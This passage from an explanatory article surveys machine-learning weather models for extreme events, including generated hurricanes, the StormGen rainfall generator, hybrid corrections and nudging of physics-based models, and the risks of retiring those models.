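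Hakim and Agrawal consider the coarse grid a major weakness. Its spacing of 2.8 degrees, or about 300 km, is too wide to represent a hurricane's core. In the unaltered forecast, Fiona's pressure was mostly 985–990 hPa, while the real storm's was 930–935 hPa, so the surroundings may seem important partly because the model's hurricane is so weak. Finer versions of NeuralGCM, started from the same altered state, still produced storms of 927 and 929 hPa. But gradient descent will exploit an error in a model as readily as a real instability in the atmosphere, and versions of one model may share errors. Hakim and Agrawal want the storms tested in a detailed physics-based model.

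### Generating rainstorms

StormGen, the rainfall generator tested on Hurricane Harvey, uses no equations of motion. Its input is normally the first six hours of a storm's rain and a short description of the desired storm, such as its length, total rain and highest rate. One network produces a best estimate of the rest of the storm, and a diffusion model then adds realistic variations to all the remaining hours at once. Running the diffusion model again with new random noise produces a different version of the storm.

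*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* describes a model trained on 268 storms in south-east Texas to generate new ones. Among the most severe 2% of reference storms, 45% had a close match in a large set of generated storms and 33% had one in an equally large set of reference storms, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 3% had a close match when storms were produced by the usual method of moving past storms to new locations.

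The network tends to make storms too long and too wet. From a single hour of rain near Harvey's landfall, its median forecast for two watersheds in Houston was 268 mm over the next 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. The reference data are one-hour forecasts from a weather model rather than measurements. The developers say its storms need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate how often such rain occurs.

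There is not yet good evidence that StormGen improves flood planning. The team tested this using altered versions of the reference storms in place of StormGen's output, and the paper gives two different figures for the improvement.

### Whether generated events can teach anything new

Suppose a generator learns only from an archive D and produces events E, from which a second network then learns. If A is the real atmosphere, information theory gives

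I(A; E) ≤ I(A; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The generated events can't reveal more about the atmosphere than the archive did, apart from any correct knowledge that the designers built into the generator.

Synthetic storms may still help in practice, because a forecasting network doesn't extract all the information in its archive. One violent storm among thousands of ordinary days has little influence on training, and a hundred plausible variations of it would have more. But the forecasting network would also learn the generator's mistakes, so one trained on StormGen's output would probably forecast too much rain.

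AI+RES avoids this limit because PlaSim produces every heatwave and the emulator is only used to choose which runs to continue. A poor emulator wastes computing time but doesn't put false weather into the sample. The new information comes from PlaSim's equations, so it is only as good as that physics-based model. The Gray Swan Factory uses NeuralGCM, which is only partly physics-based. Its equations govern the broad flow, but a network trained on ERA5 supplies the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes, perhaps in conditions absent from its training data.

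None of these three studies used the events it generated to train a weather model. *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, the abstract of a conference talk, proposes doing so with the heatwave method. GlobeNewswire reports that Sun's team found as few as five simulated extremes can substantially improve a learned model's forecasts of gray swans. This is encouraging, but it comes from a press release, and a network could improve on simulated storms without improving on real ones. Researchers could check this by taking a network trained without strong cyclones, adding a few simulated ones to its training data, and testing whether it then forecasts the real Category 5 storms that were withheld.

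### Correcting and steering physics-based models

More evidence supports hybrid systems. Messori and colleagues find that these systems give some of the largest and most consistent gains in the literature on extremes.

Most of these hybrids use machine learning to correct a physics-based forecast. The review cites a network that reduced the error in rainfall forecasts from WRF, a regional physics-based model, by 13–16% and did best on extreme events. Another reduced WRF's error in wind gusts by 47%. Around the mountain venues of the 2022 Winter Olympics, learned correction cut HRES's errors by 48% for temperature and 29% for wind speed. These figures compare corrected forecasts with uncorrected ones, which are easy to improve on, especially in mountains that a global model represents poorly.

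A result by Guan and colleagues, also in the review, is more convincing. In ECMWF's 2025 competition for forecasts several weeks ahead, their corrected versions of ECMWF's physics-based and learned models came first for every variable and lead time, against rivals that included six weather centres and the uncorrected AIFS. The competition ran in real time, so nobody could adjust a method to known outcomes.

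A network that corrects physics-based forecasts is more likely to work beyond the record if it predicts the correction rather than the temperature itself. Suppose the local record is 44 °C and a physics-based model forecasts 46 °C. A network that has learned to subtract one degree would give 45 °C, still a record. A random forest, a common method that averages past outcomes, could never go above 44 °C if it had to predict the temperature itself from local data. But predicting the correction still relies on the physics-based model making its usual errors in unusual weather.

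Other hybrids let a learned model steer a physics-based one. In spectral nudging, modellers add a term to the equations that pulls the broad circulation towards a learned forecast:

dx/dt = F(x) + L(x_learned − x)/τ

F stands for the physics-based model's ordinary equations, L keeps only the large-scale part of the difference, and τ sets how strongly the model is pulled toward the learned forecast. If τ is 12 hours, the pull alone closes 63% of the large-scale difference in 12 hours. The physics-based model still computes the smaller features.

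Canadian researchers nudged their GEM model towards GraphCast and made it more accurate without losing fine detail. Chinese researchers did the same with their physics-based global model, nudging it towards FuXi. They combined FuXi's better cyclone tracks and rain patterns with their own model's better intensities, which are the usual strengths of data-driven and physics-based models respectively.

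The most striking gain comes from the floods in northern China in July 2023. The regional model WRF needs a global forecast to supply the weather at its edges. When that forecast came from Pangu-Weather instead of the American GFS, WRF's forecasts of 400 mm of rain were useful 8.5 days ahead instead of three. This is a single flood, and ECMWF's physics-based model might also have done better than GFS.

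Steering a physics-based model with a learned one makes sense for unprecedented weather if the broad circulation is familiar and only the local result is extreme. The learned model then forecasts a circulation like those in its training data, and the physics-based model calculates the record rain. If the circulation itself is new, the learned model may pull the physics-based one towards a more ordinary one. Messori and colleagues caution that hybrids can lose skill in extreme or atypical conditions, and they ask for independent tests because much of the evidence comes from the people who built the systems.

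### What depends on the physics-based models

ECMWF and NOAA now run learned models beside physics-based ones, and forecasters at services such as the National Hurricane Center consult both. Zhang and colleagues want more verification before anyone relies on learned models alone for early warnings. Nath proposes that the models automatically alert human experts when the atmosphere differs greatly from the training data. Such an alert could come before a forecast fails, whereas statistical monitoring for drift needs weeks or months of errors. The alerts would need their own testing, because forecasts don't necessarily get worse as the weather differs more from the training data.

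Nath's group is also working with AfriClimate AI, an African research initiative, to adapt global learned models to African observations and needs. The group earlier worked with the UN World Food Programme on learned corrections to rainfall forecasts in Kenya, Ethiopia, Uganda and Rwanda. Nath warns that Africa is under-represented in the data used to build learned models. ERA5 covers Africa as completely as Europe, but its values depend more on ECMWF's physics-based model where observations are sparse.

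Learned models are so cheap to run that a government might be tempted to stop paying for the older systems. If it shut them down, most learned models could not make the next day's forecast because they would have no analysis to start from. Models that need no analysis, such as ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP, might eventually fill the gap.

A less drastic way for a service to save money would be to keep the short physics-based forecasts that go into each analysis and drop the longer ones. The learned models could still run, but forecasters could no longer check them against a model that isn't trained on the archive, as they could with GFS before the blizzard of February 2026. The service would also have no long physics-based forecasts to correct or steer.

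Replacing the short forecasts with learned ones would carry a different risk. Over oceans and other places with few observations, the analysis stays close to the short forecast, so a learned model's errors there would enter the analysis, and the next model would train on them.

Other losses would take years to appear. Without a physics-based model, researchers could not produce a successor to ERA6 in the same way, so the training data would eventually stop keeping up with the climate. They could also no longer simulate heatwaves and storms that no archive contains. Rebuilding a weather model would probably take much longer than closing one down, because the people who understood it would have moved on.
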